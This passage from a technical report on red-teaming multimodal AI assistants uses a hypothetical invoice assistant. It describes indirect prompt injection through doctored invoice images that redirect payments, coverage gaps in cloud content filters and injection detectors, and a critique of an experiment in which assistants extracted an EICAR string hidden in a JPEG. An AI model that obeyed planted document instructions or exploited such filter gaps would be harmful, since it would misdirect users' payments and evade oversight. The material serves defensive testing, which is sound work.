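Other testers start with tools made for websites. *Collaborative penetration testing suite for emerging generative AI algorithms* (Radanliev, 2025, *Applied Intelligence*) combines four of them. ZAP and Burp Suite probe a running application, while SonarQube and Fortify examine its source code. The suite also includes live monitoring, a tamper-proof log, encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and simulated attacks that use AI. Radanliev argues that conventional standards, including the Penetration Testing Execution Standard and SP 800-115, don't address the manipulation of AI models.

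According to the abstract, high-severity issues fell by 70% within two weeks. In the detailed results, ZAP and Burp Suite found 53 issues in five web applications, and the developers resolved 70% of them, or about 37, within two weeks, but that figure covers issues of every severity. A later summary gives 70% as the fall in high-severity issues within two weeks of integrating both kinds of tool, yet the detailed results for Fortify show a 50% fall in high-severity issues over three months. It seems more likely that Radanliev relabelled the 70% for all severities as a high-severity figure than that two separate measurements happened to match.

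The totals are also inconsistent. Radanliev credits the four tools with finding more than 300 vulnerabilities, but the detailed counts add up to 165, with 53 from the running applications and 112 from the source code. Dividing the study's total cost of $130,000 by its figure of $787.88 per detected vulnerability also gives 165.

Even if the 70% figure is accurate, it mainly measures how quickly the developers fixed problems. To credit the suite, one would need to know how quickly the same developers fixed those that other tools found.

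The 53 vulnerabilities were also ordinary web flaws that could occur in an application without AI. They included 10 places where an attacker could insert commands into a database, 15 where they could insert code into a web page, configuration errors, and weak login checks.

Radanliev tested machine-learning models in the separate simulations, where manipulated inputs misled them in 40% of attempts. During a three-month pilot at a financial firm, the simulations also revealed five previously undetected attack paths, which involved prompt injection into forecasting models and manipulated training data. The study therefore supports using the four conventional tools to test the application and other methods to test the model.

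The application still needs testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined an AI service for processing video and found that it used an outdated component, a flaw that a test of the model's answers alone would have missed. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the server reveal details of internal resources, and could potentially gain further privileges.

For the invoice assistant, ZAP could check whether the upload page accepts files from people who haven't logged in. Burp Suite could submit a doctored invoice, since an upload is a web request, but the tester would have to supply the invoice and judge whether the assistant drafted the right payment. If the scanners find nothing, the company still doesn't know whether the assistant follows planted instructions.

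### Whether the results can be reproducible

Conventional testers validate a suspected weakness by exploiting it, then give the client steps to reproduce the exploit. This is harder with a model because its output varies. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a tester who finds a prompt that produces a harmful reply may not know how often it will work, why it worked, or whether other people would consider the reply harmful. Ordinary security flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible and easy to explain.

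A result can be reproducible even if it varies from run to run. Over enough runs, a second tester should find that a doctored invoice succeeds about as often as it did for the first. How many runs are enough is a statistical question. Bullwinkel and colleagues used repeated runs to look for gender bias in an image generator, sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures by hand.

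Many parts of the invoice assistant don't vary in this way. If the accounting system lets the assistant's account change a supplier's bank details without approval, a tester can demonstrate this directly, and the demonstration should work every time. The injection that triggers the change might succeed only occasionally, so a report that describes only the injection will make the problem seem less reproducible than it is.

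Automated attackers also introduce variation, because a language model may write different messages each time it runs. A second tester should resend the saved messages to check a particular finding, and run the whole search again to learn how easily an attacker would discover the weakness. PyRIT makes resending possible by keeping the converted text it sent in its memory. For invoices, the tester should keep the original image files, since saving a JPEG again can alter its pixels.

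Changes by the provider are a more serious obstacle to reproducing findings than randomness. If the provider updates the model or its filters, a finding that was correct in June may be impossible to reproduce in September. Testers can reduce the problem by recording the date, the model version, the standing instructions, the filter settings and every error message, including any that show the filter was unavailable, but they can't record changes that the provider doesn't disclose. Nobody can guarantee an exact repeat on a cloud service, but a tester can still produce results that others can check while the service stays the same.

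### Recording and repairing a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues record each finding under five headings. The system is the model or application they tested, and the actor is the person they imitated. The third heading is tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the broad stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage and the steps needed to repeat it. They link tactics and techniques to ATT&CK or ATLAS where possible. The weakness is what made the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that followed. The table applies the scheme to a hypothetical finding about the invoice assistant and to the video flaw.

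| Heading | Doctored invoice (hypothetical) | Video service (Bullwinkel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| System | Invoice assistant and its accounting link | AI application that processes video |
| Actor | Dishonest supplier | Hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Indirect prompt injection through an invoice that a clerk uploads in good faith | Scan the application's services, upload a specially made file, look for internal details in the response |
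| Weakness | The assistant treats text in a document as an instruction and can change payment details | Outdated component that lets an outsider direct the server's requests |
| Impact | Payment to the wrong account | Access to internal resources and greater privileges |

The scheme makes it hard for a tester to report a strange reply without explaining who could exploit it and what damage would follow. It also covers accidents, because the actor can be an ordinary user. But none of the five headings covers how often the attack worked. A tester should add the number of attempts and successes, since an injection that works once in 200 tries may need a different response from one that works every time.

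The weakness is also harder to identify in a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues could name a recognised type of software flaw in the video service. In three other cases they blame insufficient or improper safety training, although they acknowledge having little insight into why a particular prompt produces harmful content. That may be right, but it is closer to an informed guess. An outside tester who can't see the training should describe what the model did and leave the cause open.

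The same difference affects repairs. The developers of the video service updated the faulty component and isolated it from the network, and a tester could check both changes directly. The company behind the invoice assistant can rewrite the standing instructions, change the filter settings, choose another model or reduce the assistant's permissions, but it can't retrain its provider's model.

Changes to the model or its instructions can have side effects. For example, if the company tells the assistant to distrust bank details printed on invoices, the assistant may start rejecting genuine invoices, so a retest has to include both genuine and doctored ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used with Phi-3, and warn that a repair may introduce new risks.

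OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, likewise calls for "enforceable controls" in OWASP's announcement of the list. A tester who reports a successful injection should therefore recommend changes to the software that acts on the model's reply, as well as repairs to the model.

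### A test plan for the invoice assistant

A plan for the invoice assistant can fit on one page. The tester works on a copy of the assistant with the same model version, instructions and filter settings as the live one. The copy connects to a practice accounting system that can't reach a bank, and all the clerks and suppliers are fictional. The plan excludes the provider's own infrastructure and any attempt to deceive real employees, and it lists the model's training data as untested. Before testing starts, the company confirms that the provider's terms allow each test.

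| Objective | What the tester does | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the assistant reads genuine invoices correctly | Submits ten ordinary invoices, 20 times each | A draft with the wrong payee, amount or account |
| Check whether a document can redirect a payment | Submits copies of the same ten invoices, each with a planted instruction, 20 times each | A draft that follows the planted instruction |
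| Limit the damage a misled assistant can do | Uses the assistant's credentials, without the model, to request a change of payee and a payment | The accounting system carries out either request without approval |
| Keep departments' files separate | Logs in as a clerk from another department and requests a test invoice | The assistant or the storage folder releases it |
| Check the malware scanner and its alerts | Uploads the EICAR test file to the company's storage | No alert reaches the security staff |
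| Check the content filter | Submits test images that the company and provider have approved | An image that should trigger a block reaches the model |
| Limit spending | Sets a low quota on a test account and slightly exceeds it | The assistant keeps accepting requests |

The tester stops immediately and calls a named contact if any of the following happens:

- Real personal or financial data appears.
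- A message or payment leaves the test environment.
- Code gets out of the sandbox.
- The provider issues a warning or suspends the account.
- Spending reaches the agreed limit.

In the tests of payment approval and file separation, the tester stops after one success and doesn't check how much more they could change or read. Anyone reviewing harmful images can stop at any time, in line with Bullwinkel and colleagues' advice that red teams let members disengage from disturbing material.

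The ordinary invoices provide a comparison. If the assistant sometimes gets account numbers wrong on those, a wrong number on a doctored invoice doesn't prove that the planted instruction worked. The tester therefore counts a redirection only if the draft contains the account named in that instruction. The two invoice tests require 400 runs. At 3,888 visual tokens per photograph, the images alone use about 1.6 million tokens, and the company can use that figure to set the spending limit.

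The company should read the results for the assistant and the accounting system together. Suppose the assistant follows the planted instruction in 8 of 200 runs. If the accounting system always requires approval, a clerk still has a chance to notice the wrong account. If the system accepts the change and releases the payment automatically, the company should treat the same eight failures as urgent and cut off the assistant's ability to make payments before trying to improve the model's behaviour.

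After the tests, the tester deletes the invoices, clears any memory the assistant has kept and cancels the test credentials. The tester can then submit an ordinary invoice in a new session to check whether a planted instruction still affects the assistant.

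## How content filters decide, and which inputs they inspect

In the test plan for the invoice assistant, an image that reaches the model when it should have triggered a block is a finding. Whether an image should trigger a block depends on the filter's categories and settings, and on whether the filter receives the image. Some cloud filters check typed text as soon as a customer sets them up, but check images only if the customer turns on image checking or connects the filter in a particular way.

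### From the input to a verdict

A filter first has to put the input into a form its classifier accepts. With typed text, that includes choosing which part of the conversation to check. Microsoft says the harmful-content filters in Azure's chat interface check the latest user message. Similarly, Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* advises developers who use Model Armor, Google's filtering service, to submit each new message separately, without the earlier conversation or the standing instructions. This keeps each check short, but a request whose meaning depends on earlier messages may look harmless by itself.

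Images must meet limits on format and size. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, an older guide to the classifiers behind Azure's filters, gives a maximum of 4 MB and 2048 × 2048 pixels for customers who call the image classifier directly. The invoice photograph of 2000 × 1500 pixels fits, but the company would have to shrink one of 4000 × 3000. Letters 24 pixels tall would shrink to about 12 pixels in the filter's copy. If the model receives a larger copy than the filter does, it may be able to read words that the filter can't.

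The classifier then scores the input separately in each category. Azure's categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and Microsoft's neural networks rate text or images as safe, low, medium or high. For violence in images, a toy gun is safe, a gun on display is low, a gun being used against somebody is medium, and graphic injuries are high. Software can treat these levels as numbers. Microsoft's *Multimodal API Private Preview Documentation* describes a scale from 0 to 7 on which the classifier returned only 0, 2, 4 and 6, merging each pair of neighbouring numbers.

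Next, the filter compares each score with a threshold. If s_c is the score in category c and t_c is the threshold for that category, the rule is:

Block the input if s_c ≥ t_c for at least one category c.

Suppose every threshold is 4 (medium). The filter blocks a picture that scores 4 for violence and 0 in the other three categories, because one score reaches its threshold. A picture that scores 2 in all four categories passes, even though its scores add up to 8, because the filter compares each score with its threshold separately.

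Microsoft writes in its list of default settings that it blocks content that "exceeds" the threshold, but in its guide to severity levels, the Medium setting flags content at medium severity and higher. The second description matches the rule above and is probably correct. The difference matters on such a coarse scale, because a filter that acted only above Medium would let through everything rated medium. A tester can check which description is correct by submitting an approved image rated exactly at the threshold.

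Another setting determines what happens after a match. Azure can either block the input or "annotate" it, which means passing it on with a note of what the classifier found. Model Armor has a similar mode called "inspect only". Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting in that mode to see how much the filter would block, but warns that it is useful only if the customer has also turned on logging.

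A test report should record detection and blocking separately. In a sample response from Microsoft, the jailbreak entry has "detected" set to true and "filtered" set to false, which means the service detected the attack but didn't block it. Changing a setting would fix this, but a better classifier wouldn't help.

### How the threshold trades misses against false positives

No classifier separates harmful from harmless images perfectly, so a customer has to choose which mistakes to accept. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a filter lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. The following invented results are for a violence filter tested on 20 harmful and 100 harmless images.

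| Score | Harmful images with this score | Harmless images with this score | Miss rate with the threshold here | False-positive rate with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (high) | 8 | 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 4 (medium) | 7 | 4 | 25% | 5% |
| 2 (low) | 4 | 15 | 5% | 20% |
| 0 (safe) | 1 | 80 | Not offered | Not offered |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 reduces the number of harmful images missed from five to one, but raises the number of images wrongly blocked from five to 20. Wrong blocks are a bigger problem in daily use, where harmful images are rarer than in a test set. If the company receives 10,000 images a month and 20 of them are harmful, a threshold of 4 would catch about 15 and wrongly block about 500. A threshold of 2 would catch about four more harmful images and wrongly block about 1,500 more harmless ones.

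For this reason, Google Cloud advises against using Model Armor's most sensitive setting for general categories such as hate speech. It says the setting may suit prompt injection detection in high-stakes uses, where a miss could do more harm than many false alarms. The invoice assistant might qualify, since one redirected payment could exceed the cost of having clerks check several hundred invoices. But Google Cloud still suggests starting with a middle setting for injection and testing on both good and bad examples before changing it.

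Changing a filter's threshold can't separate images a business needs from images it wants to block if both have the same severity level. Microsoft rates pictures of slaughterhouses as medium violence, the same level as domestic violence and crime scenes. The default setting could therefore block photographs that a meat company sends to a model of its own premises. Raising the threshold to High would let those photographs through, along with the other pictures rated medium.

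Azure's filter levels describe how severe the content is, while Model Armor's describe how confident the classifier is that the content breaks a rule. A clear photograph of a rude gesture might get a high confidence score but a low severity score, while a blurred photograph of a killing might get a low confidence score but a high severity score.

A "High" setting blocks the least on Azure and Model Armor, where it is a threshold, but the most on Amazon's Bedrock, where it is a filter strength. Microsoft labels its High threshold "most restrictive" and its Low threshold "least restrictive", which contradicts its own description of what each one flags. An administrator who follows those labels and picks High for safety would weaken the filter. A tester should read the threshold from the configuration and confirm its effect with a few images.

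### Four ways to filter an image

The simplest design is an image classifier, which takes the pixels and returns a score for each category. It can recognise a weapon, a wound or a hateful symbol in a picture that contains no words, but it doesn't receive the message sent with the picture. If an employee uploads a photograph of a rubbish skip and types "we've found your team a new office", the classifier receives only the photograph, so it can't detect an insult that depends on both. It also may not understand writing in the picture. It may have learned to recognise a few common slurs by their appearance, but the design doesn't ensure that it can read a sentence.

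A developer can run OCR on an image and send the transcript to an ordinary text filter. The company probably already has such a filter, and a person can check the transcript. The filter can't detect anything in a picture without words, and the transcript loses most of what the layout conveys, such as which caption belongs to which photograph.

Errors in the transcript also affect the filter's results. Suppose OCR reads 90% of harmful passages correctly, and the text filter catches 80% of those but none of the misread ones. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of harmful passages. The language of the text can lower that rate further. Microsoft has trained and tested its text classifiers for harmful content on eight languages, including English, German and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. A company with Polish suppliers would have to run its own tests on Polish text.

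A third design uses a model that judges an image and its accompanying text together. *Multimodal Public Preview Blog* (Shao, 2024) announced such a check for Azure AI Content Safety. In Microsoft's trial version, the user uploads an image and enters the accompanying text. This design could catch the insult about the rubbish skip. However, the model receives only what the developer includes in the request, which may leave out an earlier message or a second picture that changes the meaning.

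If the judge is a vision-language model, words in the picture may influence its verdict for the same reason they can influence the main model. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the judge no tools and accepting only a fixed set of answers from it, but the words may still cause it to return the wrong one.

The fourth option is to check only the reply. The filter then doesn't need to recognise every form a harmful request could take. If a request hidden in a picture produces a plainly harmful answer, an ordinary text filter can catch that answer. But the filter doesn't check what prompted the reply. If a user uploads a violent photograph and asks how many people are in it, the filter checks only the answer "three", which is harmless. An output filter may also act too late for an assistant that uses tools, because the assistant could change a supplier's bank details before it writes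 a reply.

Many services combine these designs. Suppose two filters each miss 25% of harmful images and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones, and the service blocks whatever either of them flags. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of harmful images and wrongly blocks 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of harmless ones. The pair would usually miss more than that, because two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss similar images. Extra checks also take time. Microsoft estimates that Azure's filters add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run.

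### Detecting harmful content and detecting prompt injection

A filter that checks only for harmful content would probably pass the doctored invoice, whichever of the four designs it uses. A prompt-injection detector is a separate classifier that checks for attempts to control the model, whether or not the content is offensive. A single input can trigger both, as in a sample result from Google Cloud where one prompt matches the dangerous-content filter and the injection and jailbreak filter.

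Azure's injection detector, Prompt Shields, has one part for attacks by the user and another for instructions that a third party has planted in a document. User attacks include attempts to replace the system's rules or to give the model a persona without restrictions. Microsoft lists fraud among the document attacks, including commands meant to cheat the user out of money, so in principle the detector covers the doctored invoice. It still has to distinguish a planted command from an honest supplier's notice of a new bank account, and the two could have nearly the same wording.

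The more immediate problem is that the invoice is an image. Microsoft's default settings for models that accept images include detection of user attacks in prompts, but Microsoft doesn't say whether this covers words in the image. Its older guide to Azure AI Content Safety describes Prompt Shields as scanning text. The detector for document attacks needs tagged text, and Microsoft gives no method for tagging an image.

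A cautious company would therefore assume, until a test shows otherwise, that Prompt Shields does not read the photograph. The company could run OCR first and submit the transcript as a tagged document for Prompt Shields to inspect. The model would still receive the original photograph, so any words the OCR missed would reach the model unchecked.

Azure also offers Spotlighting, a preview feature that re-encodes a document's text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's and developer's instructions and trust it less. Microsoft leaves it off by default, and warns that it makes documents longer and that the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its reply. Spotlighting doesn't yet work for agents, which limits its use for an assistant that drafts payments.

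AWS's Bedrock treats prompt attack as a filter category, like hate and violence, with its own filter strength. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* defines these attacks as user prompts meant to bypass a model's safety measures or override the developer's instructions. Developers have to tag the input before the check runs. The definition fits a malicious user better than a malicious third party, such as a supplier whose file the user submits, so a tester should try instructions from both.

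### What the cloud products cover

By default, Azure's built-in filters block hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at medium severity or above in both prompts and replies. For models that accept images, Microsoft adds a check for prompts that try to identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. Customers can choose filter settings for a model or for a single request, but Microsoft doesn't support per-request settings when the request includes an image and applies the default settings instead. A company that sends stricter settings with every request could therefore have strict checks on typed questions but only the default checks on images of invoices. It should attach the stricter settings to the model instead.

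Sources conflict on whether Azure's built-in filters inspect images. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, the filters don't offer image moderation, and customers must call Azure AI Content Safety directly. The official documentation, which deserves more weight, describes classifiers and severity levels for both images and text, but it doesn't explain exactly how the filters treat a photograph in a chat. The company can check by sending an approved test image and reading the severity scores returned with the reply.

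Bedrock customers have to create a set of filters, which AWS calls a guardrail. A guardrail filters text by default, but customers have to enable image filtering. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), image filters can cover all six of Bedrock's categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attack. In the earlier preview, AWS limited the misconduct and prompt attack filters to text.

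The categories that apply to images depend on the region. As of July 2026, all six apply in Frankfurt, Tokyo, northern Virginia and Oregon. In London, Ireland, Sydney and several other regions, image filtering is still in preview and covers only the first four. If the company moved its invoice assistant from Frankfurt to London with the same filter settings, it would lose detection of prompt attacks in images.

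The sample program in AWS's guide creates a guardrail in northern Virginia, where all six checks are available for images, but it applies the misconduct and prompt attack checks only to text. The sample may date from the preview. A developer who copies it will get a guardrail that inspects images for violence but not for prompt attacks written in them.

Bedrock also evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image. That is enough for a road sign or a short caption, but an invoice with a page of payment terms can easily be longer. AWS doesn't explain how the filter orders the words on a page with several columns. A company that processes documents could extract the full text separately and send it through the text filter as well.

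What Google's Model Armor inspects depends on how a company connects to it. As of August 2026, it can inspect images as well as text and documents only when customers call the service directly from their own software. The connection to Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, handles text and documents. Every other ready-made connection handles only text, including the one that protects Gemini models on Google's platform for building agents. An invoice assistant built on that platform could therefore have Model Armor switched on without any of its photographs being inspected.

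When a company's software calls Model Armor directly, Model Armor only reports what it finds, and the software has to do the blocking. Each request can contain only one image and no accompanying text, so the software has to submit the photograph and the clerk's question separately, and Model Armor can't assess their combined meaning. Image screening also works only through Google's multi-region services for the US and the EU. Elsewhere, Google Cloud returns a failure result, and software that checks only for "match found" could treat the unscreened image as clean.

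Documents need a separate check. Model Armor can extract text from PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, but it doesn't screen images embedded in them. Suppliers often send paper invoices as scanned PDFs, which may contain only a picture of each page. The company could convert each page to an image and submit the images one by one.

The table describes each product as of the date shown. The Model Armor column applies to customers who call the service directly and combines Google's documentation from August and October.

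| | Azure's built-in harm filters | Azure's Prompt Shields | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 | August and October 2026 |
| Typed text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Images | Yes, though a forum answer disagrees | Unknown | Yes, JPEG and PNG | Yes, JPEG, PNG and BMP |
| Text inside images | Unknown | Unknown | First 100 words | Yes |
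| Image and text jointly | Unknown; a separate Azure service does this | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Documents | Text in the latest message; files unknown | Text that the developer has tagged | Unknown | Yes, except embedded images |
| Outputs | Yes | No, but it can check what tools return | Yes, text and images | Yes |
| Categories for images | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Unknown | Six in four regions, four elsewhere | Unknown category by category |
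| On by default | Yes, at Medium | User attacks yes; document attacks optional | Text yes, images no | Child sexual abuse material always; the customer sets the rest |

Other classifiers come as separate components. OpenAI's moderation endpoint takes text or an image and returns a score for each category. When OpenAI added image support in September 2024, it covered only violence, self-harm and sexual content, while the hate and harassment categories applied to text alone. Llama Guard 4, an open model that Meta released in April 2025, judges text and images together in both prompts and replies. ShieldGemma 2, an open model that Google released in March 2025, checks images for sexual, dangerous and violent content. All three look for harmful content, so a company that adopts one would still need a detector for prompt injection. Google's Gemini models also have adjustable safety filters, which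 are separate from Model Armor and don't necessarily cover what it leaves out.

Testers can resolve some of the unknowns themselves. Both Bedrock and Model Armor let a customer submit an image to the filter without calling a model, so testers can't mistake a model's refusal for a block by the filter. A tester could submit the same approved sentence as typed text, as a clean image of the text, and as a line near the bottom of a full invoice. If the filter flags only the typed version, it probably isn't reading the text in the images. The tester then has to repeat the three submissions through the clerk's upload page, because a filter that works when called directly may not be connected to the assistant.

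## Data hidden in an uploaded image file

A content filter checks what a picture shows, but an image file also holds data that isn't displayed. An attacker can put a program there without changing the picture. Noever and McKee uploaded their JPEG with the EICAR string to test whether AI assistants would notice such data. They showed that hidden data could reach a code sandbox intact, but their results support much less than they claim in their abstract. This is partly because antivirus products aren't supposed to report the string when it comes at the end of an image.

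### What an image file holds besides the picture

A JPEG file begins with a two-byte marker for the start of the image and normally ends with another for the end. The headers, which tell a program how to decode the picture, come between these markers, followed by any metadata and the compressed pixels. Photographs usually store their metadata in a format called Exif. Exif and JFIF, another common JPEG standard, each require their own block to come directly after the start marker, so no file can strictly satisfy both, according to a note in the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. Some common software writes both blocks anyway, so programs that open photographs have to tolerate files that break the rules, and attackers can exploit that tolerance.

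Most viewers stop reading a JPEG at its end marker and ignore whatever follows. A normal JPEG has one start marker and one end marker, but the picture in SANS Internet Storm Center's *James Webb JPEG With Malware* had three of each, because the file contained three complete images. Stevens (2025), in *A JPEG With A Payload*, examined another malicious file, which had a Windows program encoded as text after the end marker. The JPEG seems to have been only a container, which other malware downloaded and unpacked.

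Some files, called polyglots, are valid in two formats at once, for example as a picture and as a script. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) identifies 15 attacks that used polyglots, along with 30 samples. In one attack, which the paper links to North Korea's Lazarus group, a malicious Word document unpacked an image and ran the script inside it.

The table shows which parts of a JPEG different programs typically use.

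| Part of the file | Image viewer | Vision-language model | Malware scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Displays them | Receives them, often after resizing | Doesn't judge what they show |
| Metadata | May display the date or camera | Usually doesn't receive it | Can search it |
| Bytes after the end marker | Ignores them | Doesn't receive them | Can search them, but may not |

To save time, many scanners first identify a file's format, then search only for malware signatures that apply to that format. If a scanner identifies a file as a JPEG, it may never look for a malicious Java program attached to the picture. Koch and colleagues cite a 2020 test by Bridges and colleagues in which four commercial products missed all 199 malicious files that were both JPEGs and Java archives. They can't prove that format identification caused the failure, but a detection rate of zero makes it plausible.

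Content filters may also ignore the hidden data. Sightengine, which sells image moderation, explains in *Do you use image metadata to moderate images?* that its filter uses only pixel values. It ignores file names, headers and Exif data because anyone can change them.

### The EICAR experiment

Noever and McKee took a JPEG of a single white pixel and added the test string after the end marker. Windows programs such as File Explorer and Paint opened the file without errors. The researchers then uploaded it to Microsoft's Copilot and to assistants running GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. Newer models have since replaced those four.

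The tests followed four protocols. The first checked whether the image would reach the assistant without triggering an alert. GPT-4o described a one-pixel colour image and mentioned nothing unusual. In the second, the assistant had to separate the hidden string from the picture and save it as its own file. In the third, it had to rebuild the string from pieces or from a reversed copy, to test whether it could help hidden data get past a scanner that searches for an exact sequence. In the fourth, it received the whole image as encoded text, the form email uses for attachments, and had to convert it back.

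Noever and McKee also submitted files to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus products. They report that 63 of 66 scanners flag the plain test file, but only 1 of 55, a machine-learning scanner from Gridinsoft, flagged the JPEG. Four more scanners flagged the part that GPT-4o had extracted.

That last number is surprisingly low, because about 60 scanners should have recognised the test file if GPT-4o had recovered all of it. Noever and McKee don't explain the count, but they note that the hash they computed, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, differed from the standard one because of an extra space at the end. The specification allows such a space, so it shouldn't have prevented detection. GPT-4o's code may instead have discarded the characters at which it split the file, as many programming languages do by default, so that the extracted part no longer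 began with the full string.

In the abstract, the researchers say the file was "potentially executed". But the commands they describe in the body displayed the string and computed its hash, which reads the bytes without running them as a program. The test file is a program for DOS, Microsoft's operating system of the 1980s, and the sandbox accepted Linux commands. Linux can't run a DOS program without an emulator, and the researchers don't mention using one.

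The abstract also claims success with all four protocols across several platforms, but the detailed results differ sharply between services.

| Assistant | Response to the image | What it did with the hidden string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Described a single pixel | Extracted and rearranged it in the sandbox, then offered files for download |
| Copilot | Didn't flag any malware | Reported readable words from the string |
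| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Described a blank or white image | Wrote code to extract it, but couldn't run the code on the file |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Described a blank or white image | Wrote code to extract it, but couldn't run the code on the file |
| Grok-2 | Returned an error | Nothing |

Only OpenAI's sandbox carried out the whole sequence, and the evidence for the fourth protocol is weak. In the reply Noever and McKee quote, GPT-4o provides code to convert the text back into an image and offers to do the conversion, but doesn't report having done it.

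Copilot's response is odd because a single white pixel can't display words. It must have received text from the file some other way, such as through a program that read the raw upload or something the testers typed. If a service passes raw file contents to its model, the model could receive hidden data that the image encoder wouldn't pass on.

The paper is also inconsistent about where the string was hidden. The abstract places it in the metadata, but the body places it after the end marker. A company that relied on the abstract might delete the metadata from its images and leave the hidden string in place.

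### What scanners should do with the test file

Noever and McKee treat the scanners' silence about the JPEG as evidence that the image masked the string. But EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006), the official specification, requires the string to come first in the file. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), published by a standards body for antivirus testing, sets out the rule step by step. A scanner should report the test file if all of these conditions hold:

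- The file begins with the unmodified 68-character string.
- The whole file is no longer than 128 bytes.
- Anything after the string is a space, a tab, a line break or one other permitted control character.

A JPEG with the string at the end doesn't meet the first condition, because its first byte doesn't match. The 54 scanners that didn't flag the image therefore followed the specification. AMTSO considers it a false positive when a scanner detects the string inside another document, so Gridinsoft's alert was arguably a mistake.

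Abrams (1999), in *Giving the EICAR Test File Some Teeth*, which Noever and McKee cite, observed that most scanners ignored the string if anything came before it, but that the specification left unclear whether they should. EICAR tightened the definition in 2003, after many antivirus products mistook a worm for the harmless test file because the worm's file began with the string. The limits on length and trailing characters stop malware from hiding behind the string in this way.

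Scanners do look inside some files. EICAR offers the test file in a zip archive and says a good scanner should find it there. MalwareTips' *Verified clean*, an automated report, shows 62 of 68 scanners flagging that archive, although some may recognise the archive itself, which has been in circulation since at least 2006, without looking inside. The archive differs from the altered JPEG because ordinary software unpacks it into an exact copy of the test file, while ordinary image viewers never turn the end of a JPEG into a separate file.

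An assistant that can run code weakens this distinction because it can extract the hidden part on request. A scanner could still catch the test file once the assistant saved it separately. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center applied this principle in a program that contains the test string and writes it to disk as a new file. By convention, scanners should ignore the program and report only the new file, but many now report both.

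The experiment is therefore more informative about what happened after GPT-4o extracted the string. Nothing visibly stopped GPT-4o, which could mean that the sandbox had no scanner, that the extracted file didn't meet the specification, or that a scanner recorded the event without blocking it. Noever and McKee couldn't tell which, because they had no access to OpenAI's alerts and only GPT-4o's description of the sandbox.

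The researchers don't report uploading the plain test file for comparison with the JPEG. This would have shown whether the disguise was necessary, since the service might have accepted the plain file too. They did have GPT-4o fetch an Excel file from a website and offer it for download. That file contained the string, but an Excel file is also a container, so this doesn't replace the missing test.

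Even detecting the plain file would prove little. AMTSO recommends the file only for checking that a scanner is installed and active, and points out that antivirus products are not required to detect it. Abrams notes that a scanner with four-year-old signatures can recognise the string and still miss recent viruses. He also recommends limiting conclusions to what a test supports. For example, renaming the test file to look like an archive checks whether the scanner examines files with that name, but not whether it can open an archive.

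### File inspection and content filtering

The experiment shows that in early 2025, OpenAI's sandbox gave its user a copy of the image with the extra bytes still attached, so any inspection or cleaning on upload didn't remove data after the end marker. This holds however antivirus products treat the test string, because the assistant couldn't have separated the data from the image if it had already been removed.

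It is unknown how reliably this happened, because Noever and McKee quote only one GPT-4o reply for each protocol and don't say how many times they tried. A fixed upload process would probably treat the same file the same way each time, but the model might choose different code on another run or decline to help. Gemini and Claude failed to run their own scripts because of the tools they had, so their failures don't show that the two services inspected files more carefully.

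The experiment doesn't show anything about content filters, because a white pixel gives them nothing to detect. Getting GPT-4o to split the file wasn't a jailbreak either, since the file was harmless and splitting it breaks no obvious rule.

A test of the invoice assistant should therefore include a separate image for each protection. A normal-looking invoice with harmless extra bytes after the end marker would test file inspection. An invoice with an instruction printed among the payment terms would test the prompt-injection detector. Cleaning should remove the extra bytes from the first file but would leave the printed instruction in the second.

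### Whether hidden data can spread from the sandbox

The test string left the sandbox only as a file that the user could choose to download. Noever and McKee acknowledge that most such experiments amount to users playing pranks on themselves. But they argue that a user could download a manipulated file and pass it on, so a worm or trojan could spread through a network much as it does by email. They also argue that the assistant gives attackers "uplift" because it readily guides them through several stages of handling malware.

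A download can cross the sandbox's boundary, so the first argument is correct on that point. But a user who uploads malware already has a copy and could email it directly. Passing it through an assistant would help mainly if colleagues trusted files from the assistant more than email attachments, or if the company's scanners checked email attachments but not the assistant's files. Both are possible, and a tester could check for the scanning gap with the plain EICAR file.

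The uplift argument is weaker on this evidence because the assistant split a file and reversed some text, which a beginner can do with a few lines of code. Showing uplift would require comparing people with and without the assistant's help on a task that is hard without it.

The invoice company has more reason to worry if the supplier is the attacker and the assistant files attachments automatically. The supplier sends a real-looking invoice with a program hidden after the picture data, and the assistant saves the original file in a shared folder that employees and security software may treat as safe. A clerk who opens the file in an image viewer sees only the invoice, and the program doesn't run. But malware already on an office computer could fetch the file and extract the program, as in the attack that Stevens analysed.

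### Repairs and what they cost

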